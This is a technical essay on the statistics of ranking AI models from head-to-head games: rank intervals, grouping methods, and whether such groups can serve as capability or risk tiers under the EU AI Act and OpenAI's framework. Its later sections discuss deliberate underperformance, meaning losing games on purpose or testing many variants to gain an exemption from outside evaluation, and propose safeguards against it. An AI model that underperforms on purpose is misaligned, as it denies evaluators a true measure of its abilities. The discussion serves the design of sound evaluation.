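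In the example, the quasi standard errors are 38 points for A, 0 for B and 178 for C. The standard error of the gap between A and C is the square root of 38² + 178², or 182 points. B's value is zero because B, as the only link between A and C, adds no error of its own to any gap, not because its strength is known exactly. This calculation is exact for three models but approximate for a larger pool.

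Quasi-variances work poorly for one-sided records because they produce symmetric intervals. A leaderboard can instead publish a downloadable table of profile-likelihood intervals for the rating gaps and the corresponding win probabilities. For A and B, the win probability interval is 60% to 78%. After an isolated 20–0 record, the exact interval for the gap has no upper limit, but the corresponding win probability interval, 83% to 100%, is easier to interpret.

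### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the range of positions that the results leave open for a model. Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, publishes one under the name "rank spread", calculated from the models' separate confidence intervals:

- A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower limit is above its upper limit.
- Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit.

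This method ignores the covariance between ratings. In the example, it gives both A and B a rank interval of 1–2, although the interval for their gap puts A first and B second.

Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed a method based on gaps, which *csranks* (2024) implements in software. To find the possible ranks of one model, the analyst takes these steps:

1. Estimate the gap between that model and every other model, with a standard error for each gap.
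2. Use the bootstrap to find a multiplier $c$ such that the intervals of $c$ standard errors around the gaps all contain their true values together in 95% of experiments.
3. Count the models that are clearly stronger, $N^-$, and clearly weaker, $N^+$, according to these intervals.
4. Report every rank from $N^-+1$ to $d-N^+$.

To cover the ranks of all models at once, the analyst chooses $c$ so that, with a chosen confidence, the intervals for all pairs contain their true values simultaneously. The same software can also find a set that contains the true top three models, or the top $K$ for any other $K$, with a chosen confidence.

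The correction is necessary because comparing many pairs of models creates many chances to find a false difference. If 39 models were equally strong, testing each of the 741 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 37 false differences on average. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides 5% by the number of comparisons. It is slightly stricter than the bootstrap multiplier, which accounts for correlations between the gaps.

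Gao and colleagues construct a rank interval for one model chosen in advance. They use an ordinary 95% interval for that model and widen every other model's interval to slightly more than $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ standard errors, or about 2.7 for $d = 39$ models. The guarantee does not hold if the analyst picks the model because it came first. It also relies on the limit on the widest gap discussed earlier.

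*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) uses a single joint confidence region for all the models' average win rates. The order of two models is settled if the region contains no point where their win rates are equal. This avoids a separate correction for each pair, but the region allows for every combination of errors, so comparisons of individual pairs are very conservative.

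The next table compares the methods for 39 models with equal, independent errors.

| Method | What the 95% guarantee covers | Gap needed to settle an order (standard errors of the gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | One gap chosen in advance | 1.96 |
| Arena's rule with 95% intervals | No joint guarantee | 2.77 |
| Bonferroni, 38 gaps | One model's rank | 3.21 |
| Gao and colleagues | One model's rank | 3.30 |
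| Bonferroni, 741 gaps | All ranks | 3.99 |
| Joint region of Chatzi and colleagues | All ranks | 7.39 |

Errors in the judging can also make a rank interval wrong. Chatzi and colleagues built rank intervals for 12 language models from Chatbot Arena data. Intervals based only on an AI judge's verdicts often disagreed with human preferences. Using a small set of human votes to correct for the judge's errors made the intervals significantly more likely to contain the human ranking.

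Niu and colleagues publish rank intervals for their ten models, with GPT 5.6 Sol at 1–1 and the next two models at 2–3. They resample the pages the models had to rebuild but keep the judges' predicted preferences fixed. Only 1,872 of the 10,000 comparisons had human votes, so the narrow rank intervals leave out much of the possible judging error.

### A certain rank with an unknown gap

One-sided results make it easy to tell which of two models is stronger. Six straight wins are enough to order a single pair at the 5% level, and 15 are enough after a Bonferroni correction for 741 pairs.

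| Record | 95% interval for A's lead (Elo points) | A's rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20–0 | At least 277 | 1 |
| 520–480 | −8 to 35 | 1–2 |

The longer record measures the gap to within about 22 points either way, but that isn't precise enough to show which model is stronger. The sweep does show which is stronger, though it gives no upper limit for the gap.

Whether a one-sided record counts as significant can depend on the test. After the correction for 741 pairs, the p-value must be below 0.000067. The 19–1 and 20–0 records pass the exact test, but 18–2 does not. No record of 36 games or fewer can pass the Wald test, because the statistic never gets large enough. A leaderboard that ranks models by corrected Wald intervals could therefore leave the order of two models undecided even after one beats the other 20–0.

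An infinite estimate does not settle a rank either, since a single game between two groups of models can produce one.

### Why "no clear difference" does not define groups

Many leaderboards group models with similar ratings. The simplest way is to cut the list at fixed scores, but the groups then depend on the anchor and, for one-sided records, on the penalty. Suppose the top group starts 500 points above B, and A beats B 20–0. The Jeffreys penalty puts A 645 points above B, which is inside the top group, while unit-normal priors put A only 460 points above B, which is outside it.

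Another way is to join models that the data cannot separate, but this fails. Suppose A, B and C play 50 games per pair. A beats B 29–21, B beats C 29–21, and A beats C 33–17.

| Pair | Gap (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 57 | −23 to 137 |
| B and C | 57 | −23 to 137 |
| A and C | 114 | 32 to 196 |

Models A and B are not significantly different, and neither are B and C. But A is significantly stronger than C, even after correcting for three comparisons. B could go in a group with either A or C, and the results don't favor either choice. Putting all three in one group would combine A and C despite their significant difference.

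Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which does not solve the problem. With the average rating fixed at zero, A's interval runs from 10 to 104, B's from −46 to 46, and C's from −104 to −10. B's interval overlaps both of the others. Arena's formula gives A a rank spread of 1–2 and C a rank spread of 2–3. Both spreads include rank 2, so A and C count as tied even though A's whole interval is above C's.

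In a long list, joining every pair of neighbours whose intervals overlap can put models of very different strength in one group. In the chess ratings of Plomecka and colleagues, neighbouring models are 43 points apart on average and the narrowest interval is 66 points wide, so this rule would probably join long stretches of the ranking.

Overlapping groups represent the results more accurately. A leaderboard can give A the letter "a", C the letter "b" and B both letters, so two models share a letter only if the data do not separate them. The drawback is that B belongs to two groups.

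### Models with shared strengths

Instead of testing pairs, an analyst can fit a model in which some competitors have exactly the same strength. Masarotto and Varin (2012), in *The ranking lasso and its application to sport tournaments*, do this by maximising

$$\ell(\theta)-\lambda\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}|\theta_i-\theta_j|.$$

The squared penalty described earlier shrinks gaps but almost never makes them exactly zero, because its pull weakens as a gap closes. The absolute-value penalty pulls with the same strength however small the gap is, so it can close the gap completely. For two models with $w_{ij}=1$, it has the same effect as moving $\lambda$ wins from the winner to the loser, stopping if the record becomes even. With $\lambda=2$, a 12–8 record gives two equal strengths, and a 20–0 record gives the same 382-point gap as 18–2.

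Masarotto and Varin set each weight $w_{ij}$ to one over the maximum-likelihood gap to avoid shrinking large gaps too much. This fails when a team wins or loses every game, so they add a light squared penalty to the fit that supplies the weights. For an isolated 20–0 record, their setting gives a gap of about 1,613 points, so the weight is very small. The light penalty therefore affects how readily the method joins the two competitors.

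The analyst also has to choose $\lambda$. *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021), which uses a similar penalty to analyze academic journals, notes that a larger $\lambda$ produces fewer groups. Masarotto and Varin choose $\lambda$ with AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that weigh fit against the number of groups. For the 32 teams in the National Football League's 2010–11 season, AIC gives nine groups and BIC gives seven.

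Teams in the same group need not be equally strong. The BIC fit puts Kansas City and Denver together, although their maximum-likelihood strengths give Kansas City an 80% chance of winning on neutral ground. Atlanta and Baltimore share a group under both criteria, but the 90% interval for Baltimore's chance of beating Atlanta at home runs from 9% to 90%. The method grouped these two teams because the season's results were too little evidence to separate them.

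Masarotto and Varin also tested predictions by fitting half of the season's games and forecasting the rest. They report the total negative log-likelihood, where lower is better.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 139.9 |
| Groups from BIC, strengths refitted without the penalty | 131.6 |
| Groups from BIC, penalised strengths | 117.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from shrinking the gaps, since the groups alone account for about a third. Forecasting a 50% chance for each of the 128 remaining games would have scored about 89, better than all three. The test shows that half a season is too little data for maximum likelihood, but it is weak evidence that the groups are real.

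Santi and Friel (2025), in *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model*, use a Bayesian approach that treats the groups as uncertain. Each competitor belongs to a block whose members all have the same strength, so any member would beat another half of the time. The software repeatedly draws a possible set of blocks and strengths, drawing more often those that fit the results well and are plausible under the prior. An analyst can then count how often a competitor falls in the strongest block.

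Santi and Friel applied the method to 23 seasons of men's professional tennis, with 105 players in each. The players fell into three or four groups in most seasons, and the strongest group was small from the mid-2000s to 2018, when a few players dominated. They also describe a related Bayesian method by Pearce and Erosheva, called rank-clustering, whose prior can make nearby strengths exactly equal.

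The prior on the number of groups can have a large effect on the result. Santi and Friel deliberately chose one that favours few groups. Before any match results are considered, it gives an 80% chance that all 105 players are equally strong. Finding three or four groups despite this prior is fairly good evidence that tennis players differ in strength, but the exact number of groups is less certain.

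The three models that played 50 games per pair illustrate the effect. They can be grouped in five ways. The table gives the approximate probability of each grouping, calculated from the BIC, first with all five equally likely in advance and then with Santi and Friel's prior at the setting they used for tennis.

| Grouping | Equal prior probabilities | Santi and Friel's prior |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C together | 23% | 88% |
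| A and B together, C below | 34% | 5% |
| A above, B and C together | 34% | 5% |
| All separate | 7% | 2% |
| A and C together, B apart | 2% | Under 1% |

With the same 150 games, the probability that A and C belong in the same group is 25% under one prior and 89% under the other. More games would reduce this difference.

### Why group boundaries move

Groups based on significance tests also change with the number of games, even when the models do not change. The next table assumes that A, B and C keep the same win rates.

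| Games per pair | Gap between A and B (standard errors) | Gap between A and C (standard errors) | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.2 | None |
| 50 | 1.4 | 2.7 | A and C |
| 200 | 2.8 | 5.5 | All three pairs |

A leaderboard might place all three models in one group after 10 games per pair but would separate them all after 200. Even a small true difference becomes significant if the models play enough games, so the number of groups depends partly on how much data the organiser collected.

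Adding models to the pool can also move a tier boundary. The p-value for A against C is 0.0063, below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0167 for three pairs. If two more models join, there are ten pairs and the limit falls to 0.005. A and C would then no longer count as different, even if the new models' games did not change the estimated gap or its standard error. In practice, games against shared opponents could make the estimate of the gap more precise, which would make a difference easier to detect.

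In the ranking lasso with equal weights, a new model rated between two others pulls them closer together and can merge them into one group. A new model rated above or below both pulls them in the same direction, so its penalty terms don't change the gap between them. A model could therefore change groups because another company released a new one.

### Reporting the probability of membership

A leaderboard can report the probability that a model belongs to a group instead of giving it a single label. For a group defined by a fixed score, this probability is the share of posterior draws in which the model is above that score. After an isolated sweep, counting resampled fits instead of posterior draws would always give 0% or 100%.

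Suppose the group contains models at least 400 points ahead of B. If A beats B 20–0, the probability that A belongs to the group is 73% with unit-normal priors and 95% with the Jeffreys prior. The difference comes entirely from the prior, so a report should name the prior here too.

When the groups are also uncertain, a model's probability of being in the top group can be misleading. With equal prior probabilities in the three-model example, C has about a 24% probability of being in the top group, but most of that probability comes from cases where all three models form a single group. A report should therefore also give the probability of each possible number of groups and, for important pairs, the probability that the two models are in the same group.

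Santi and Friel also recommend showing the range of plausible groupings. They find the grouping with the smallest average distance from all the draws. They then construct a credible ball around it, which is the equivalent of an interval for groupings, and report the groupings at the ball's edge. In the three-model example with equal prior probabilities, they would report one grouping that puts B with A and another that puts B with C.

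## Whether the groups can serve as capability or risk tiers

A statistical group, whether it comes from overlapping intervals, as in Arena's rank spread, or from a clustering method, describes how well the results separate the models. A tier has consequences. A regulator or developer attaches a duty to it, such as outside testing before release or a halt to training. People may use a leaderboard to support any of three claims:

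1. Model A is stronger than model B on this contest.
2. A belongs to a higher capability class than B.
3. A poses a higher risk than B.

A 20–0 record in independent games is strong evidence for the first claim, which needs nothing beyond the ranking.

For the second claim to hold, the contest must measure the capability that defines the class, and the class must have a boundary that does not depend on which models take part. Suppose two models race 20 times to break into the same test server. If A always takes nine minutes and B always takes ten, A wins 20–0, but both belong to the class of models that can break into such a server.

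The third claim also needs evidence linking the capability with harm. Risk depends on a model's abilities, its safeguards, and who can use it. A filter that blocks requests for malware can lower the risk without changing the model's chess rating.

### Rules that compare models with each other

The best argument for relative tiers is that some legal rules are relative. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51 (AI Act Service Desk, including amendments up to July 2026), a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Meeting this definition depends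 on how a model compares with others, so head-to-head results can provide relevant evidence.

The class is defined mainly by capability, although its name includes "risk". According to the Act's preamble, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, so regulators do not have to prove a link to harm for each model. A developer can contest the classification, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm commentary, warns that evidence of good safeguards is not enough. The developer has to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission has broad leeway in deciding whether the model matches the most advanced ones.

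The Act also sets an absolute threshold. Regulators presume high impact capabilities in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point arithmetic operations, though the Commission must amend this number when necessary to reflect the state of the art. When the Commission classifies a model on its own initiative, it considers the criteria in Annex XIII. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the first criteria listed are the number of parameters, the training data and the amount of computation, none of which can be learned from contest results.

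Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest a way to apply the relative definition. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, but it does not represent the Commission's position. In their worked example, they combine four public benchmarks into one score, with weights from a statistical analysis of more than 30 models:

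$$\text{score} = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98C - 5.25.$$

The letters stand for the share of correct answers in tests of general knowledge, science, maths and coding. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an example of a reference model, scores 0.99, which becomes the threshold. A model with perfect marks would score 4.90.

If the weights are fixed, adding a new model does not change any other model's score, but the threshold still moves. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend resetting it every six months so that it falls between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest. They note that some models may then no longer count as "most advanced".

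They would also replace a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum. A perfect score, like a 20–0 record, sets only a lower limit on ability. Contests between models have no fixed maximum as long as someone can find an opponent of similar strength.

The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, uses a different comparison. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators assess their models. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists two exceptions: the developer has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) adds that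 developers do not have to publish summaries of their safety documents for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer".

The comparison is based on benchmark performance and similar architecture, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers seldom know the architecture of a competitor's model, so they mostly compare their own models. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example that Anthropic, once it had demonstrated the safety of Opus, its largest Claude model, could rely on that work for the smaller Sonnet if it applied similar safeguards.

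### Testing a candidate against a reference model

Under either rule, a developer who wants to avoid the extra duties needs to establish an upper limit on the candidate's ability. The candidate has to fall short of the most advanced models under the Act, and be no more dangerous than a model that has already passed a safety assessment under the Code. A one-sided record can establish such a limit with few games if the contest measures the right capability.

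If the candidate loses all 20 games against the reference model, the exact one-sided method described earlier gives 95% confidence that its win probability is below 14%, which means it is at least 317 Elo points lower. The next table applies the same method to the running example, with A as the reference and B as the candidate.

| Record (A–B) | Upper limit on B's win probability, 95% confidence | Upper limit, 99% confidence | B is weaker by at least (Elo points, 95% confidence) |
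|---|---|---|---|
| 20–0 | 13.9% | 20.6% | 317 |
| 19–1 | 21.6% | 28.9% | 224 |
| 18–2 | 28.3% | 35.8% | 162 |
| 17–3 | 34.4% | 42.1% | 112 |

The infinite estimate after a sweep causes no difficulty, because the claim is only that B is at least a certain distance behind.

A close record is much weaker evidence that the candidate is no stronger than the reference. After a 10–10 result, the 95% upper limit on the candidate's win probability is 70%, so the candidate could be 146 points stronger. If two models are equally strong, an organiser needs about 620 games for an 80% chance of showing that the candidate's win probability is below 55%. Finding no significant difference after 20 games is therefore a poor reason to call a candidate "similarly safe".

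If a candidate wins every game against weaker models, the results can show that it is above one threshold but not that it is below a higher one. Such games are therefore least useful for the strongest new model, which has no stronger opponent.

Developers want their models to win on a public leaderboard, but they may also benefit from losing if a low rating could exempt a model from outside evaluation, and losing 20 games on purpose is easy. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that if a regulator gets substantially better results with the developer's stated method, the regulator's results should count. They also expect damage to a developer's reputation to discourage deliberate losses. A low score on a public benchmark could put off customers, but a private match against a reference model would carry less of that risk.

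### Thresholds that do not move with the pool

A model's relative tier can change even when the model does not. In the first combined leaderboard of Plomecka and colleagues, GPT-5.5 ranked first of 23 models with a rating of 310.6. After 16 more models joined, the same version ranked fifth with 283.6, about 140 points behind the new leader. If the top tier contained every model within 100 points of the leader, GPT-5.5 would have dropped out of it, even though it could still do anything dangerous that it could do before.

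Plomecka and colleagues describe their ratings as "conditional on the model pool". Moving the anchor to a different model would not change this, because no point on the rating scale corresponds to a particular level of ability.

OpenAI's own thresholds describe abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full production of a biological threat without human help |
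| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or a lasting fivefold acceleration |

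These thresholds also involve comparisons, but against fixed baselines. The High level in biology compares the help a model gives with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. The levels for self-improvement use OpenAI's researchers and its rate of progress in 2024 as baselines. The release of a competing model does not change these baselines.

A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. If OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, the framework requires it to halt further development. OpenAI links the thresholds to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It makes this link through threat models, which describe how someone could use a capability to cause such harm, but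 a game rating comes with no threat model.

OpenAI's treatment of its model Astra shows how a company can make such a decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. In its September post *Path to Astra*, the company named Astra as its first model at that level.

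GPT-6 Astra is fourth on the combined leaderboard of Plomecka and colleagues. A top tier that included it would also have to include the three models above it, which come from Google and Anthropic. Their results in chess, poker and bargaining are very weak evidence about whether their cyber capabilities are similar to Astra's.

A frozen reference model can combine some advantages of both approaches. If the organiser keeps one version of a model, with the same settings and surrounding software, a new candidate's record against it does not depend on which other models join the pool. The organiser still needs separate tests to show what the reference model can do, because without them the boundary is only a point on the rating scale.

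### When another contest reverses the order

Plomecka and colleagues report a chess rating of 50 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 435 for GPT-5.4 mini. The 385-point gap implies that Claude Opus 4.6 has about a 10% chance of winning a game between them. The 95% intervals for the ratings, −41 to 114 and 376 to 484, are far apart, so any reasonable grouping by chess rating would put GPT-5.4 mini in the higher group.

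On the combined leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 leads by 66 points, 147 to 81, and the intervals again do not overlap. It also has the higher rating in each of the other nine games. Its lead ranges from 6 points in Four in a Row, where the intervals overlap, to 602 in checkers, where it should win 97% of the time.

More chess games would not resolve this, because each order can be correct for the contests that produced it. A test with the 25% line used below would place Claude Opus 4.6 clearly behind GPT-5.4 mini in chess and clearly ahead of it in checkers, although both are board games with no hidden information. If results do not carry over from chess to checkers, there is little reason to assume they carry over to writing malware.

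The combined leaderboard also reflects a choice of tasks. It gives ten games equal weight, and a different set of games could change the order. A capability tier therefore needs an argument for its choice of tasks, based on the threat model or the purpose of the rule, because the ratings contain no information about which tasks matter.

The amount of computation each model uses during play may also affect the result. In chess, GPT-5.4 mini produced about 15,900 tokens (short pieces of text) per turn and Claude Opus 4.6 about 6,100. In checkers, Claude Opus 4.6 produced nearly twice as many as GPT-5.4 mini. Token use cannot be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.6 was also ahead in Lines of Action with far fewer tokens. But a rating describes a model with particular settings, and a model that loses with little computation might win with more. OpenAI, by contrast, intends its evaluations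 to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities.

### Placing a developer by its best model

Comparisons of AI developers often use one model to represent each developer. The Future of Life Institute, for example, compares the testing practices of eight companies using GPT-5 for OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic and so on. For capability, the obvious choice is each developer's highest-rated model, but which model rates highest depends on the task.

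Plomecka and colleagues rated 14 OpenAI models and 12 Anthropic models. Each row of the next table uses each company's highest-rated model in that row's game.

| Game | OpenAI's best | Anthropic's best | OpenAI's lead (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | 143 |
| Chess | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | 122 |
| Word Association | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 117 |
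| Coin Game | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | 108 |
| Poker | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 |
| Bargaining | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 22 |
| Checkers | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 |
| Lines of Action | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | −103 |
| Four in a Row | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | −118 |
| Dots and Boxes | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | −191 |

OpenAI leads in seven of the ten games, though its lead in checkers is too small to mean much. But on the combined leaderboard, Anthropic's best model is 43 points ahead of OpenAI's. That comparison uses only one model from each company, and GPT-6 Astra has a higher rating than Claude Fable 5.2 in only four of the nine games they share. The poker comparison uses older models because the poker data do not include Claude Fable 5.2.

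For a risk tier, it makes sense to use the best model in each area, since someone who wants to cause harm can choose whichever released model is most useful. A developer's flagship may not be its most dangerous model in every area. Public ratings also leave out unreleased models, although OpenAI assessed Astra before its release.

Choosing the highest rating also biases the estimate upward. If a company enters 14 equally strong models, each with an independent standard error of 20 points, the highest rating will exceed their true strength by about 34 points on average. With five models, the average excess is about 23 points. The organiser can avoid this bias by choosing the best model from one set of games and estimating its strength from another.

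A developer who wants a low rating is more likely to get one by testing repeatedly. Suppose a candidate qualifies for an exemption if it wins at most one of 20 games. A model with a true win probability of 25% has a 2.4% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten variants of that strength, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The developer should therefore have to register and report every attempt.

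### The cost of a wrong label

A wrong label can have very different costs depending on its direction. If a dangerous model gets a low label, people may suffer severe harm. If a harmless model gets a high label, its developer pays for unnecessary safeguards or delays a useful product. Let $c_m$ be the cost of missing a dangerous model and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. The low label has the smaller expected cost only if the probability that the model belongs in the higher tier is below

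$$\frac{c_f}{c_f+c_m}.$$

This limit is 5% if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Suppose that a candidate model belongs in the higher tier if it would win more than 25% of its games against the reference, and that all win rates are equally plausible before the match. The probability that it belongs there is then 0.2% after losing 20–0, 1.9% after losing 19–1 and 7.5% after losing 18–2. If the low label requires this probability to be below 5%, the candidate gets it after losing either 20–0 or 19–1. With a 1% limit, it must lose every game to get the low label.

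These probabilities depend on the prior. If the candidate directly succeeds a model already in the higher tier, it is probably strong, so the same record should leave more doubt that it belongs in the lower tier. The relative harm of a false label and a missed one also differs between tier boundaries. Under OpenAI's framework, a false Critical label could halt development, which is much more harmful than adding unnecessary safeguards before release. But missing a Critical model could also be far worse than missing a High one.

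### A decision procedure

The following procedure combines a fixed task threshold with a reference-model test. The numbers are examples, and a regulator or developer would have to justify its own.

1. **Define the claim.** State the capability, the harm it could cause and the duty attached to the tier. For example, the tier might cover models that can find and exploit important software vulnerabilities without human help.
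2. **Set a task threshold.** Experts choose 30 independent tasks that represent this capability and decide what success rate would be dangerous. Suppose it is 10%. A model at that rate would fail all 30 tasks only 4% of the time, so a model that solves none is probably below the threshold. A model that solves seven or more is probably above it, since a model with a 10% success rate would do so less than 3% of the time.
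3. **Choose reference models.** Pick two or three models that assessors have placed in the higher tier, including the weakest available, and freeze their versions and settings. The contest should use the same kind of task, with a program or an independent expert deciding the winner.
4. **Set the margin and the number of games.** The candidate falls clearly short of a reference if the upper limit on its win probability is below 25%, a gap of 191 Elo points. With 20 games at 95% confidence, this means at most one win.
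5. **Test the candidate at full strength.** An outside evaluator should control the settings, allow a generous computing budget and look for deliberate underperformance. If the evaluator suspects it, OpenAI's framework suggests either overcoming it or using a conservative upper bound on what the model could really do.
6. **Assign a class.** Use the following rules, which include a class for unclear results.

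| Fixed tasks solved | Games against the reference models | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more of 30 | Any result | Higher tier |
| None | At most 1 win in 20 against every reference | Lower tier |
| Anything else | Anything else | Undetermined |

The lower tier requires evidence from both the comparisons with reference models and the fixed tasks. A candidate may be much weaker than every reference model and still be able to do something dangerous, which the fixed tasks might reveal. It may also fail all 30 tasks because of a problem with the test, in which case a good record against the reference models would be a warning that the task result is misleading. Because a candidate must pass every test to be placed in the lower tier, using more reference models does not raise the chance of a false low label.

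A good record against a reference model is not enough to put the candidate in the higher tier, because the threshold in this example is absolute. It could be enough under a relative rule such as the AI Act's. Nine wins in 20 games would show with 95% confidence that the candidate's win probability is above 25%. The next table gives the chance of each result in a single match under such a rule.

| Candidate's true win probability | Clearly short of the reference (0–1 wins) | Undetermined (2–8 wins) | Above the 25% line (9 or more wins) |
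|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 26% | Under 1% |
| 10% | 39% | 61% | Under 1% |
| 25% | 2% | 94% | 4% |
| 40% | Under 1% | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | Under 1% | 25% | 75% |

The undetermined class is large because 20 games are too few to classify most models near the line. Increasing the number of games from 20 to 100 raises the chance of a clear and correct result from 39% to 99% for a candidate that wins 10% of its games, and from 40% to 94% for one that wins 40%.

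If the organiser plans to extend unclear matches, the rules have to account for testing the results twice. Limiting the chance of error to 2.5% at each test keeps the total below 5%. The candidate then falls clearly short if it wins at most one of the first 20 games, or at most 16 of all 100 if the match is extended.

Suppose B has solved none of the 30 tasks and A is the only reference model. B goes into the lower tier if it lost to A by 20–0 or 19–1. If it lost by 18–2 or 17–3, its tier is undetermined, even though A is clearly stronger. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the organiser would use 99% limits for both tests. B would then go into the lower tier only if it lost 20–0 and failed at least 44 tasks without a success.

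A candidate whose tier is undetermined needs more testing. Until the results are clear, the duties that apply depend on whether placing it too low or too high would do more harm. If placing it too low would be much worse, it should have the higher tier's safeguards until then. The organiser should repeat the procedure when the developer changes the model or its tools, because a different system played the old games.
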